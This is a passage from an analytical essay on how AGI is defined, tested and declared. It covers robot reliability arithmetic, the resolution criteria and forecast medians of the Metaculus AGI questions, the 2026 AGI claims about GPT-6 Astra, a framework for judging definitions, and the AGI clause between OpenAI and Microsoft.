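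The best model in Artificial Analysis's simulation was GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, which scored 71 out of 100 with partial credit and fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse, but none put any laundry into the washing machine. Across 90 dishwasher trials, they placed a total of five dishes in the rack. The models could get the robot to the appliance but had great trouble picking things up there.

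These results may reflect poor controls rather than a lack of physical understanding in the models. RoboCurve also had Astra stand three bottles upright with real arms. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. With new tools for adjusting speed and sending several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10 and typically took four minutes. Laurente-Ticong stresses that nobody had changed the model. Similarly, a low score on ARC-AGI-3 may reflect a harness that discards the model's reasoning.

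### Twenty steps in a row

A robot with a good success rate on single movements can still be poor at building furniture, as the example of the 20-step bookcase showed. The table extends the example to other success rates and adds the chance that at least one of five independent builds succeeds. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of completing a bookcase is *p*²⁰.

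| Success rate per step | Complete bookcase | At least one success in five builds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 48% |
| 95% | 36% | 89% |
| 99% | 82% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

A robot can fail at no more than one step in a thousand if it is to be about as dependable as most people would want. Harder movements quickly lower its chance of completing the whole task. If a kit had eight screws and the robot succeeded with each one 36% of the time, the rate Gemini Robotics 2 achieved with the light bulb, it would get all eight in on the first try about once in 3,500 builds.

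Real steps aren't fully independent, but some evidence suggests the formula is a reasonable guide. Apple trained a humanoid in simulation on actions such as opening doors, sitting down and crawling, then tested it in six unfamiliar homes. According to Thompson's log, the robot completed 91% of single actions and 70% of chains of three. If the steps were independent, it would have completed 0.91³, or 75%, of the chains. The actual rate was slightly lower, possibly because an action that ended badly left the robot in an awkward position for the next one.

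The formula underestimates the success rate of a robot that can correct its mistakes. If the robot with a 95% rate detects every failed step and gets one more try at it, both tries fail only 0.25% of the time, and the robot completes 95% of its bookcases instead of 36%. If it detects only half of its failures, it completes 59%. Both figures assume that a failed step does no damage, which is optimistic for a screw in soft chipboard.

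A robot's ability to recognise a mistake can matter as much as its dexterity. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* calls knowing when a task is done one of the hardest challenges in robotics, and gives the example of checking that a light bulb is tight before moving on. A model that can find a reversed panel in a photograph, as in Epoch AI's inspection test, could instruct a robot to remove it. However, Astra typically takes three minutes per photo, so checking one photo per step would add an hour to a 20-step build.

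### Why one video isn't enough

In October 2026, Thompson asked for only one demonstration of assembly, which an unreliable robot can provide by trying often enough. Even a success on a single attempt, announced in advance and filmed without cuts, is weak evidence of reliability. A robot with a 5% success rate would pass one time in twenty, so by the usual 95% standard of confidence, one success rules out only rates below 5%. To show with the same confidence that a robot succeeds at least 95% of the time, testers would need 59 successes in a row, or 299 for a 99% success rate.

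A single driving test is better evidence of a person's ability than a single demonstration is of a robot's, because examiners know from long experience how drivers who pass tend to drive afterwards. Nobody has that experience yet with a new kind of robot. The examiner also chooses the route, and the learner can't submit the best of ten drives. A first demonstration is still worth reporting, because it shows that a task is possible. A single success can also support a claim to a record, such as the one in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, which described one job as the "longest horizon, most complex task" that a humanoid had completed autonomously.

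Testing for median-human performance also requires measuring how well people do the same tasks, but the household trials above mostly compare robots with other robots. Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a version that had less training, and Google DeepMind compared Gemini Robotics 2.5 with its predecessor. By contrast, ARC Prize could compare Astra with a human baseline on ARC-AGI-3.

"Human-level" is a vague claim unless we know how often people fail at the same job. Figure's *Scaling Helix* described the company's package-sorting robot as "approaching human-level dexterity and speed". Epoch AI judged the robot in an hour-long Figure sorting demonstration to be roughly four times slower than an average worker, and it estimates that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Those estimates are useful for deciding whether to buy a robot, but they don't measure how often people fail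 at the work.

Some physical tests have a human comparison. According to Thompson's log, the humanoid Tiangong Ultra finished a half-marathon in 2 hours 40 minutes in April 2025, about 20 minutes faster than the average untrained person. Running is unusual because races record finishing times for large numbers of people. In Drone-Bench, AI models fly a small drone to find and follow someone in an office. Claude Fable 5 beat the baseline on four of the test's five parts, but a team of humans and AI working together set that baseline, so it doesn't show how well an ordinary person flies a drone.

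Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, has proposed that robots should complete 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places, with only spoken instructions. This standard is much clearer than "useful in a strange home", but the 80% is a target, not a measurement of how people perform. It is also more lenient than it sounds, because a robot could meet it with an overall success rate of 64% by completing 80% of the tasks in 80% of the places and none in the rest.

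A human baseline for the coffee test wouldn't be hard to collect. Testers could send a hundred randomly chosen adults into the same unfamiliar kitchens as the robot and record whether each made coffee within the time limit, how long it took and what they broke. The median adult would probably succeed every time with a simple filter machine, so the robot would have to be nearly perfect to match that, but many adults might give up on an elaborate espresso machine.

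The furniture test needs such a baseline even more, because people sometimes assemble furniture incorrectly. If the median adult assembled only 80% of wardrobes correctly at the first attempt, a robot would need to get each of 20 steps right 98.9% of the time to match that rate. If the median adult assembled 98% correctly, the robot would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time, which allows about a tenth as many mistakes.

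## Resolution criteria and the forecasts that depend on them

Anyone who forecasts the date of AGI needs a rule for telling when it has arrived. On a forecasting site, that rule is the question's resolution criteria, the written conditions that settle it. The two best-known AGI questions are on Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction. By October 2026, about 1,800 people had forecast when the first "weakly general" AI system would appear, and about 1,900 had forecast the first "general" one. Each question sets four tasks for a single system. Only the general question includes a physical task, but the conditions differ in too many other ways for the gap between the two dates to show how many years the demand for a body adds.

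### Four tasks without a body

The weakly general question opened in January 2020. Its early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, had AGI in the title. The site later renamed it, and it is now Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). People who quoted the early version as a forecast of AGI were quoting a forecast of these four achievements:

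- The system must reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots.
- It must score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In "the jug didn't fit in the cupboard because it was too tall", "it" means the jug. If "tall" becomes "low", "it" means the cupboard.
- It must reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages.
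- It must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores an underground temple, and visit all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus described all four tasks as easy for "a typical college-educated human". That can't be quite right for the mathematics task, which requires a 75th-percentile SAT score, because three-quarters of students who take the SAT score below that level and most of them are applying to college.

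The 100-hour limit on the game mainly restricts how much a system can practice. At 60 frames a second, it allows 21.6 million frames, whereas game-playing programs of that period often trained on billions. The early wording also required that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Taken literally, this would disqualify almost any model trained on the internet, however good it was at mathematics. Forecasters who discussed the question in 2025 quoted a version without the SAT limit.

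### Four tasks with a model car

The general question followed in August 2020. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a mirror of it on a play-money betting site, lists the conditions in full. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send text, pictures and sound and are instructed to expose the machine. It must also average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on its first attempt at each. Finally, given suitable robot hardware and human-readable instructions, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, on its own.

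The tasks only have to be "completable by at least some humans", which is a strange description of this set. A patient hobbyist can build the car. The expert score that Thompson quotes for MMLU is just under 90%, but that estimate assumes specialist performance in every subject, and possibly nobody alive could average 90%. Neither task is set at the level of the median human.

The pass rule for MMLU has also changed. Manifold's text requires a 90% average and at least 75% in every subject. The March 2026 copy of the Metaculus criteria in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* requires only the average. MMLU has 57 subjects, so a model that scored 91% on 56 of them and 40% on the last would average just over 90%. It would pass under the later text but fail under Manifold's, even though Manifold promises to use the same criteria as Metaculus.

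One successful build is enough, with no limit on time or attempts, so an unreliable robot could pass by trying often, as it could with Thompson's furniture test. The length of the job makes this harder. If the kit took 300 steps and a robot got each one right 99% of the time, it would finish about one car in twenty. The Turing test requirement is similarly loose, because the system must pass "reliably" but a single demonstration counts as proof.

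### One system or several

Both questions require a "unified" system. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or report its progress and name the parts in front of it while it builds the car. Metaculus intends this requirement to exclude anything "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks" like the four on the list.

Without this clause, people could pool the best results of several systems. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) relays posts on X in which people did so for the weakly general question. They credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. (The article also misreports the 75th percentile as 75% accuracy.) Pooling does little harm here, because GPT-4.5 is the newest of the three and could presumably do what the older two did. Anyone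 can check this by giving it the other tests.

It matters far more when the abilities belong to different kinds of machine. For example, a language model might meet the three non-physical conditions of the general question while a separate robot, with its own control program, builds the Ferrari.

| Candidate | Turing test, MMLU and APPS | Model car | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | Pass | Fail | Not general |
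| Robot alone | Fail | Pass | Not general |
| Both, with results pooled | Pass | Pass | General |
| Both, under the unified clause | Pass, by one system | Pass, by another | Not general |
| Language model controlling the robot | Pass | Pass | Depends on how they are joined |

The third and fourth rows have identical machines and differ only in the rule for counting them. Thompson accepts demonstrations on separate platforms, and so would say that this pair had passed.

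The last row is the most likely case in practice. The criteria allow any "appropriate actuators", so a borrowed robot is acceptable, and a dispute would be about the software. In HomeBody, GPT-6 Astra picks from a library of ready-made skills. If the library held only general skills, such as gripping and turning, it would be reasonable to treat the model and the library as one system. But a stored routine for this particular Ferrari would be the sort of specialised part that Metaculus wants to exclude. Most real systems will fall between these two cases, and the criteria don't specify a cutoff.

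### Do four tasks add up to generality?

*AI Risk timelines* (Colbourn, 2026) relied on AGI forecasts to argue that there was a 10% chance of AGI that year. A commenter called fergusq objected that such forecasts aren't about AGI. Apart from the Turing test, the conditions for resolving them are narrow tasks, such as building a model car, and a system that can do these tasks needn't be good at anything else. fergusq thought a company might one day build a system to meet all the conditions just for the publicity.

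Colbourn replied that the unified clause requires one system to do all four tasks without special training for them, and that such a system would have to be general enough to do many others.

But the clause doesn't mention training. As fergusq pointed out, a developer could train GPT-5 further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The result would be a single network with no separable parts, and it could describe its reasoning and report on its game. It might also become worse at unrelated tasks. The 100-hour limit wouldn't prevent this, because the developer could train the model on very similar games first. Colbourn granted the point and added that nobody seemed to be doing it.

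fergusq is right about the wording. Metaculus does ask for a system "applicable to many problems", but it includes no test of whether the system is. Colbourn's reply has some practical force all the same. Companies build their leading models for a huge range of uses, and if one of those models happened to pass all four tests, that would be decent evidence of wide ability. The same scores from a system trained for the list would be evidence of very little. The criteria treat the two alike. A tester could tell them apart by adding a few tasks chosen after the developer had finished training.

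The ambiguity also affects the forecasts. If half the forecasters expect a lenient ruling in 2027 and the other half expect a strict one in 2035, the community median may be a year that hardly any of them consider likely.

### Tests that nobody runs

A system can have an ability for years before anyone demonstrates it. The organisers of the Loebner Prize last held the contest in 2019 and never awarded the silver medal. Metaculus requires only a test of that type, but somebody still has to organise one, and the Metaculus administrators have taken the requirement to mean well-informed judges who are trying to identify the machine. The Atari game has the same problem, since a company gains little from spending 100 hours of play on a game from 1984.

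*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay on OpenAI's browser-using agent, argues that the weakly general AI question has been "resolved in spirit" since 2020 and remains open because of the game requirement and the clause requiring a single unified system. Its examples are GPT-3, which handles text, and Agent57, a DeepMind program that plays Atari games. These are separate systems, so they settle the question only for someone who accepts pooling their results. A trader on the play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the same two requirements. When that market opened, the median Metaculus forecast was 18 October 2025, but that date passed without the question resolving.

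How long a neglected test delays a question's resolution depends on how likely someone is to run the test. If the chance is 30% each year, the probability that someone has run it is only 51% after two years (1 − 0.7² = 0.51), even if a capable system existed from the start.

Under the rules, a "confident credible statement" from a system's developers can resolve either question without a public demonstration, and a vote by the question's author and two AI experts can resolve the general question. The official date is the day the system and its capabilities became public, even if the ruling comes much later. That date is still delayed if nobody has tried out one of the system's abilities.

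This backdating may explain why Metaculus forecasters put about a quarter of their probability for the weakly general question on dates already past. On 26 October 2026, the lower quartile was 23 September 2026. Some forecasters may have thought an existing system would qualify once somebody checked, and others may not have updated an old forecast.

For the question about weakly general AI, I expect testing to account for a good part of the remaining wait, since language models have long handled exams and Winograd schemas.

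Robots still struggle with precise assembly, so the car-assembly task would probably delay resolution of the general question even if testers were willing to run every part of the test.

### How the medians moved

In August 2025, the median Metaculus forecast was April 2027 for the weakly general question and July 2032 for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The table shows both medians from later copies of the site, with the middle half of the forecast in brackets where the copy includes it.

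| Date of copy | Weakly general | General |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 to June 2030) | July 2032 (November 2027 to December 2041) |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| March 2026 | Not in the copy | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

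In the 11 months from August 2025 to July 2026, the weakly general median moved 16 months later. A median can move later without forecasters losing confidence, because early dates pass while the question stays open. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance of a date before 9 January 2026 and a 50% chance of one before 19 April 2027. If the probability between those dates was spread evenly, about 36% of the total was on dates that had passed by late July 2026. With the same assumption about the later dates, the median of the remaining probability was July 2029. The actual median was almost a year earlier, so forecasters may have become more optimistic. This estimate is rough, and it would be weaker if many forecasters were already leaving probability on past dates.

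From July to October 2026, the community's median forecast moved almost a year earlier for weakly general AI and almost two years earlier for general AI. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in that period is an obvious possible cause, but a community median doesn't show why it moved.

Manifold's mirror gives a later date for the general question, 2036, partly because it reports a mean instead of a median. A forecaster who thinks 2028, 2031 and 2060 are equally likely has a median of 2031 and a mean of about 2040. Even a small chance of a very late date can make the mean later, with little effect on the median.

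### What the gap measures

In August 2025, the median date for the general question was just over five years later than for the weakly general one. The gap was just over four years in July 2026 and just over three in October 2026. This narrowing doesn't necessarily reflect faster expected progress in robotics, because the general question also has a longer and harder Turing test, a knowledge exam that may be beyond any individual, and a programming test, and it omits the Atari game. The two questions also don't have exactly the same forecasters.

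A question with several conditions resolves when a system meets the last of them, so the effect of any one condition depends on the others. Suppose the weakly general question resolves in 2027, and a system meets every condition of the general question except the car by 2029 and builds the car in 2030. The questions resolve three years apart, but removing the car requirement would shorten the gap by only one year. If no system passed the two-hour Turing test until 2031, removing the car requirement would not shorten the gap at all. To isolate the effect of the body, Metaculus would need a third question, identical to the general one but without the car requirement.

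### Surveys that ask about jobs

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a standard that leaves out the body but is otherwise demanding, under which AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2019 about machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

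| Forecast | Human standard | Physical work | One system? | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general | Typical college-educated person | None | Yes | 2027 |
| Metaculus, general | At least some humans | One model car | Yes | 2030 |
| AI Impacts | Human workers | Included | Not required | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional | Mostly excluded | Not stated | 2050, if before 2100 |
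| Zhang and colleagues | Median paid worker | Included | No | 2060 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out physical work, but its forecast date is later than the one for AI Impacts' definition, which includes it. Leaving out physical work therefore doesn't guarantee an early date. The comparison can't show how many years requiring a body adds, because the Institute's human standard is very high and the two surveys asked different people at different times. The 2060 forecast is the hardest to compare with the rest because Zhang and colleagues collected it before GPT-3 existed.

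The Institute's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Someone who accepts both figures would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), so their own median date would be later than 2050.

AI Impacts has better evidence about the effect of wording, because it varied the question within one survey. In 2023 it asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when they could do every occupation. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the answers should have been close. The median was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. That 69-year difference is far larger than any gap between the Metaculus questions.

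Forecasters' track records don't settle which dates to trust. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. That is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late. But Metaculus forecasters who once expected weakly general AI by October 2025 were too early. These findings are compatible because Todd scored what the systems could do, while the Metaculus date also depends on someone testing a model on Montezuma's Revenge.

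## Declarations of AGI in 2026 and who may make them

Metaculus publishes the criteria for resolving each question in advance. Most people who announced in 2026 that AGI had arrived gave no such criteria, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, first made the claim using criteria an interviewer had given him.

### The *Nature* commentary

In a *Nature* commentary published early in 2026, Chen and colleagues define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (Feser, 2026) quotes their explanation that such a system needs both breadth, or abilities in areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, or strong performance in each area. They judge how much breadth and depth is enough by comparison with clear examples of general intelligence, above all people.

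Chen and colleagues compare AI with individual humans and don't specify a percentile. According to Johnson, Chen concludes that if individual people have general intelligence, current models do too. Chen and colleagues don't require autonomy, a body or perfect accuracy, and they use tiers of evidence rather than a single pass mark. They also complain that industry leaders judge AI by its profitability, and so demand a reliability or originality that nobody expects of an individual person.

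Chen and colleagues' evidence doesn't quite fit their definition. "Almost all cognitive tasks" is a demanding standard, and an olympiad medal shows only that a model is extremely good at one kind of task. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics on the test battery by Hendrycks and colleagues, but none for storing new memories. Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models state falsehoods by saying that people have false memories and biases too. That is a reasonable reply about errors, but it wouldn't excuse a missing ability, because a person with some false memories can still form new memories.

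*Turing cycles* (2026), an online reply, objects that the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", which has definitions of its own. A model could be generally intelligent in Chen and colleagues' sense and still not outperform people at most economically valuable work, which OpenAI's charter requires of AGI.

Feser, a philosopher, rejects the definition altogether. He considers it circular, because "cognitive" tasks are usually just tasks that require intelligence. He also considers it too broad, because a definition based on tasks can't distinguish intelligence from a good imitation, just as defining gold as a yellow metal can't distinguish it from pyrite. Finally, he argues that skill in mathematics or language is a result of intelligence rather than intelligence itself. In his view, intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining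 them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another.

Borrowing from Searle, he adds that computers process symbols without understanding them and so can only imitate intelligence. He compares them to stage magicians. However good a trick is, we know it isn't real magic because we know the kind of methods magicians use.

A tester can easily avoid the circularity by listing the tasks without calling them cognitive. Feser's other objections would apply to any list, but they don't affect a definition based on performance. One commenter on his post asked whether his argument meant there was any specific behaviour that computers would never manage. Unless there is, Feser could be right about the nature of intelligence and a machine could still pass every test. Chen and colleagues call such a machine intelligent, and Feser's argument is an objection to that description, but it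 gives no reason to doubt the test results.

### Huang's billion-dollar company

The investment firm Sequoia made a looser claim at about the same time. Briggs quotes its definition in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*: "AGI is the ability to figure things out." Sequoia conceded that the definition was imprecise and that AI agents still fail, but it described an agent that took 31 minutes to do the kind of search a good recruiter does. Briggs objects that a line fitted to data also "figures out" a value for a point outside that data. The comparison is unfair because an agent can change its plan when it reaches a dead end. Still, Sequoia's definition doesn't specify which things an AI must figure out, how often, or compared with whom.

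Huang first claimed in March that AGI had been achieved, on the Lex Fridman Podcast. In the podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman asks how far away we are from an AI that could "essentially do your job", meaning that it could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, with a team of agents and some humans. He suggests 5, 10, 15 or 20 years. Huang answers, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI."

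Huang's explanation relied on Fridman not having specified how long the business had to last. "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever," he said. He suggested that an AI agent might create a simple app that a few billion people used for 50 cents, and that the business could close soon afterwards. He gave no example of an AI that had done this. A minute later he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

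Fridman's question contained two standards, and each of Huang's two answers fits one of them. Huang's job is running Nvidia, so if the test is doing his job, he gave AI no chance. The other standard, building a billion-dollar company, let him count one lucky success. If each agent has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a hit and people launch 100,000 of them, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Building a billion-dollar company is far beyond the median human, but a machine that fails 99,999 times out of 100,000 isn't performing at any human's level.

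Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more cautious soon after that interview. R&D World reports that he called himself "70 to 80% there", which could describe either how far AI had come or how sure he was. He expected AGI within a couple of years and said it would still be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer. This description roughly sets a minimum level of performance on nearly all such tasks, and it leaves out physical work.

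### The claims of September

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman suggested that in a few years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. AGI Society quotes a firmer statement of his from Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

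Three days after the release, Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He credited Astra and mentioned that it had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

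| Claim | Reference class | Task set | Conditions | Pass rule | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, early 2026 | Individual humans | Almost all cognitive tasks | Autonomy and perfect accuracy not needed | Increasingly demanding evidence, no single test | Not needed |
| Sequoia, early 2026 | "A human", not specified | Figuring things out | None given | None given | Not mentioned |
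| Huang, March | Founder of a technology company | Start, grow and run a company worth over $1 billion | Humans may help; success may be brief | One success, or the possibility of one | Not mentioned |
| Brockman, before Astra | None given | Intellectual tasks on a computer | None given | A minimum level on almost every task | Outside the task set |
| Brockman and Huang, September | None given | None given | None given | None given | Not mentioned |

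None of these claims requires AGI to have a body, and only Chen and colleagues argue that it doesn't need one. The others don't answer LeCun's objection about household robots. Thompson, whose definition requires a body, logged the September statements without declaring 100%.

The people who introduced the term can't settle the matter either. Gubrud's 1997 definition includes industrial and military operations, so it covers many more tasks than Brockman's, but it doesn't specify a group of humans, a test or a rule for passing, and it is vague about bodies. Goertzel told Musser that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Gubrud and Goertzel can say with authority what they meant by the term, but companies that use it now may mean something else.

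### Testing the claim about Astra

AGI Society, which has a conference and a journal on AGI research, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, its table has no direct results for Astra and refers to evidence from earlier GPT models. That evidence is reasonable for the imitation game, because Astra can presumably converse at least as well as those models. It is weaker for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain through its design, because the result depends on how well the designers understand the particular system.

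AGI Society reviews proposals including the coffee test and a Robot Student Test, but the Astra results it summarizes cover reasoning, programming, web browsing and other computer work. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Without human scores on the same tasks, these percentages aren't enough to tell whether Astra is above or below the median person.

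Within days of the two declarations, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI attributes the proof to an internal model more capable than Astra, and says that Astra then formalized and verified it. AGI Society points out that an ability shown by one system isn't necessarily an ability of another, so the proof can't count as Astra's discovery. Crediting Astra with it would be like pooling different systems' results on a Metaculus question, although the mistake is easier to make when one company owns both models. Formalizing a proof is impressive, but people can often check a proof they could never have found.

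ARC Prize measured Astra's best-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9% depending on the harness, but declined to call the model AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", which, taken literally, includes physical skills such as riding a bicycle. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize admits that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the benchmark measures only one part of intelligence, and that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

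Marcus answered Huang with a test of ten substantially different tasks, which he had chosen with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. They would treat success on at least eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. This rule falls between an average and a minimum, because a machine gets no extra credit for being superb at one task but can fail two completely and still pass.

Allowing two failures makes the standard much easier for an ordinary person to meet. If someone applied the same rule to ten independent abilities, each with a pass mark at the human median, 56 of the 1,024 possible combinations of passes and failures would include at least eight passes. About 5% of people would therefore meet the standard, compared with 0.1% if all ten passes were required. If every pair of abilities correlated at 0.5, under the same assumptions as in the earlier calculation, 3 in 11 people would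 pass instead of 1 in 11. A machine with no body could also meet the standard, unless at least three of the abilities were physical.

Marcus and Brundage didn't set their tasks at the median. Forrester, a consultancy that considers Astra AGI, objects that several of the ten look more like tests of superintelligence. If at least three are beyond an ordinary person, that person can't complete the eight needed to pass. Passing would still be good evidence that a machine was general, though a machine could fail and still match an ordinary person. Forrester also points out that Marcus helped write another definition, the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues, before turning to these ten tasks. Using two tests is fine if their author says beforehand which one will decide whether a machine is AGI.

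### A framework for judging definitions

Aguilera Briones proposes a way to judge definitions of AGI before anyone applies them to a machine. His framework, DAF-AGI, gives each definition a mark of high, partial or low on five criteria:

- Operationalizability is whether competent testers working independently could agree on the result.
- Generality requires either a wide range of tasks, fixed before anyone sees the machine's results, or success on tasks for which nobody prepared the machine.
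- Explicitness on autonomy is whether the definition states if a machine must set its own goals. Either answer can earn a high mark, but silence earns a low one.
- The reference standard is the human group or other threshold that the machine must match, and the definition has to describe it precisely enough to test.
- Procedural stability is whether the rule keeps the same meaning over time, with a record of any changes.

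He sorts published definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement, and scores one example from each. His example for the performance family is his own composite of common phrasings.

| Family | Example | Operational | General | Autonomy | Reference | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | "Better than humans at most cognitive tasks" | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
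| Economic substitution | OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Position on a scale | Google DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Profile of mental abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A sixth position sets no threshold, on the grounds that people disagree about intelligence partly because they value different abilities. Aguilera Briones doesn't total the marks, since that would hide the differences between definitions.

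The performance family does worst because the claimant can choose the tasks. A developer could test a model on fifty tasks, keep the thirty on which it beats people, and announce that it outperforms humans at a wide range of work. Aguilera Briones warns that a claimant who also selects the benchmark has too much control over both the criterion and the verdict, even if the scores are accurate. OpenAI's launch post is a milder case because ARC Prize designed the benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, and ran the tests. But OpenAI chose which score to advertise, and wrote that Astra "saturates" the benchmark with 99.9%, the higher of the two headline scores.

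By these rules, the one-sentence definition of AGI as median-human performance plus a body would get a partial mark for its reference standard, because it gives a percentile without a population, and a low mark for autonomy, which it doesn't mention. Some of Aguilera Briones's marks look generous. The ability battery scores high on operationalizability, for example, even though two graders can choose different tests and get different totals. He accepts that other people need to try the framework before anyone can call it reliable.

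The framework also includes an unscored audit of a definition's governance. It records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal it, and who may change the rules. Aguilera Briones designed the framework for public verdicts with legal or financial consequences. A government that wants early warning of danger might reasonably choose a looser definition and accept some false alarms.

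### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft tied commercial rights to the arrival of AGI. Aguilera Briones reconstructs its history from press reports and the companies' disclosures. Under the terms in force from 2019, OpenAI alone apparently decided whether it had built AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and to offer its models through the Azure cloud service, until AGI. OpenAI would still declare when it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim.

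Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms of their agreement again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and the remaining payments no longer depended on any technological milestone. The companies didn't explain why in their public announcements. The difficulty of defining AGI is one possible reason, but they may also have had ordinary commercial reasons.

The effect of a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have depended on its date. In September 2025, OpenAI's own decision would apparently have been enough. In January 2026, the panel would have had to agree before Microsoft's exclusive rights ended. When Brockman said in September 2026 that "we're there", Microsoft's licence was already non-exclusive and its payment arrangements no longer depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

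While exclusive rights depended on AGI, OpenAI had a financial reason to declare it early and Microsoft had one to delay it, whatever either company intended. An outside panel was a sensible remedy for that conflict, but a panel also needs a criterion. If it had to apply wording as loose as that of OpenAI's charter, the panel would have had to define AGI as well as verify it, by deciding which humans to use as the standard, which work to include and how much counts as "most".

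### Four possible judges

| Judge | Who writes the criterion | Interests at stake | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Often the developer, if anyone | Investment, contracts and regulation | Whatever the developer publishes or lets others test |
| Benchmark's owner | The owner | The standing of its benchmark | Published methods and results, but not private tasks |
| Forecasting site's administrators | The question's author | The site's reputation | The written conditions |
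| Contractual panel | The companies that sign the contract | Commercial rights, for the companies | Only what the companies disclose |

A developer knows its system best and can test it before anyone else, but it also has the most to gain or lose. Aguilera Briones notes that saying AGI has arrived can help a company raise money, while saying it is still distant can help it avoid regulation. Huang runs a company that supplies chips to the developer, and according to The Next Web, the post in which he declared AGI also promised 400,000 more of them. Critics have interests too. Marcus's ten tasks, for example, are part of a bet. These interests don't make anyone's verdict false, but they are a reason to want a criterion that other people can apply.

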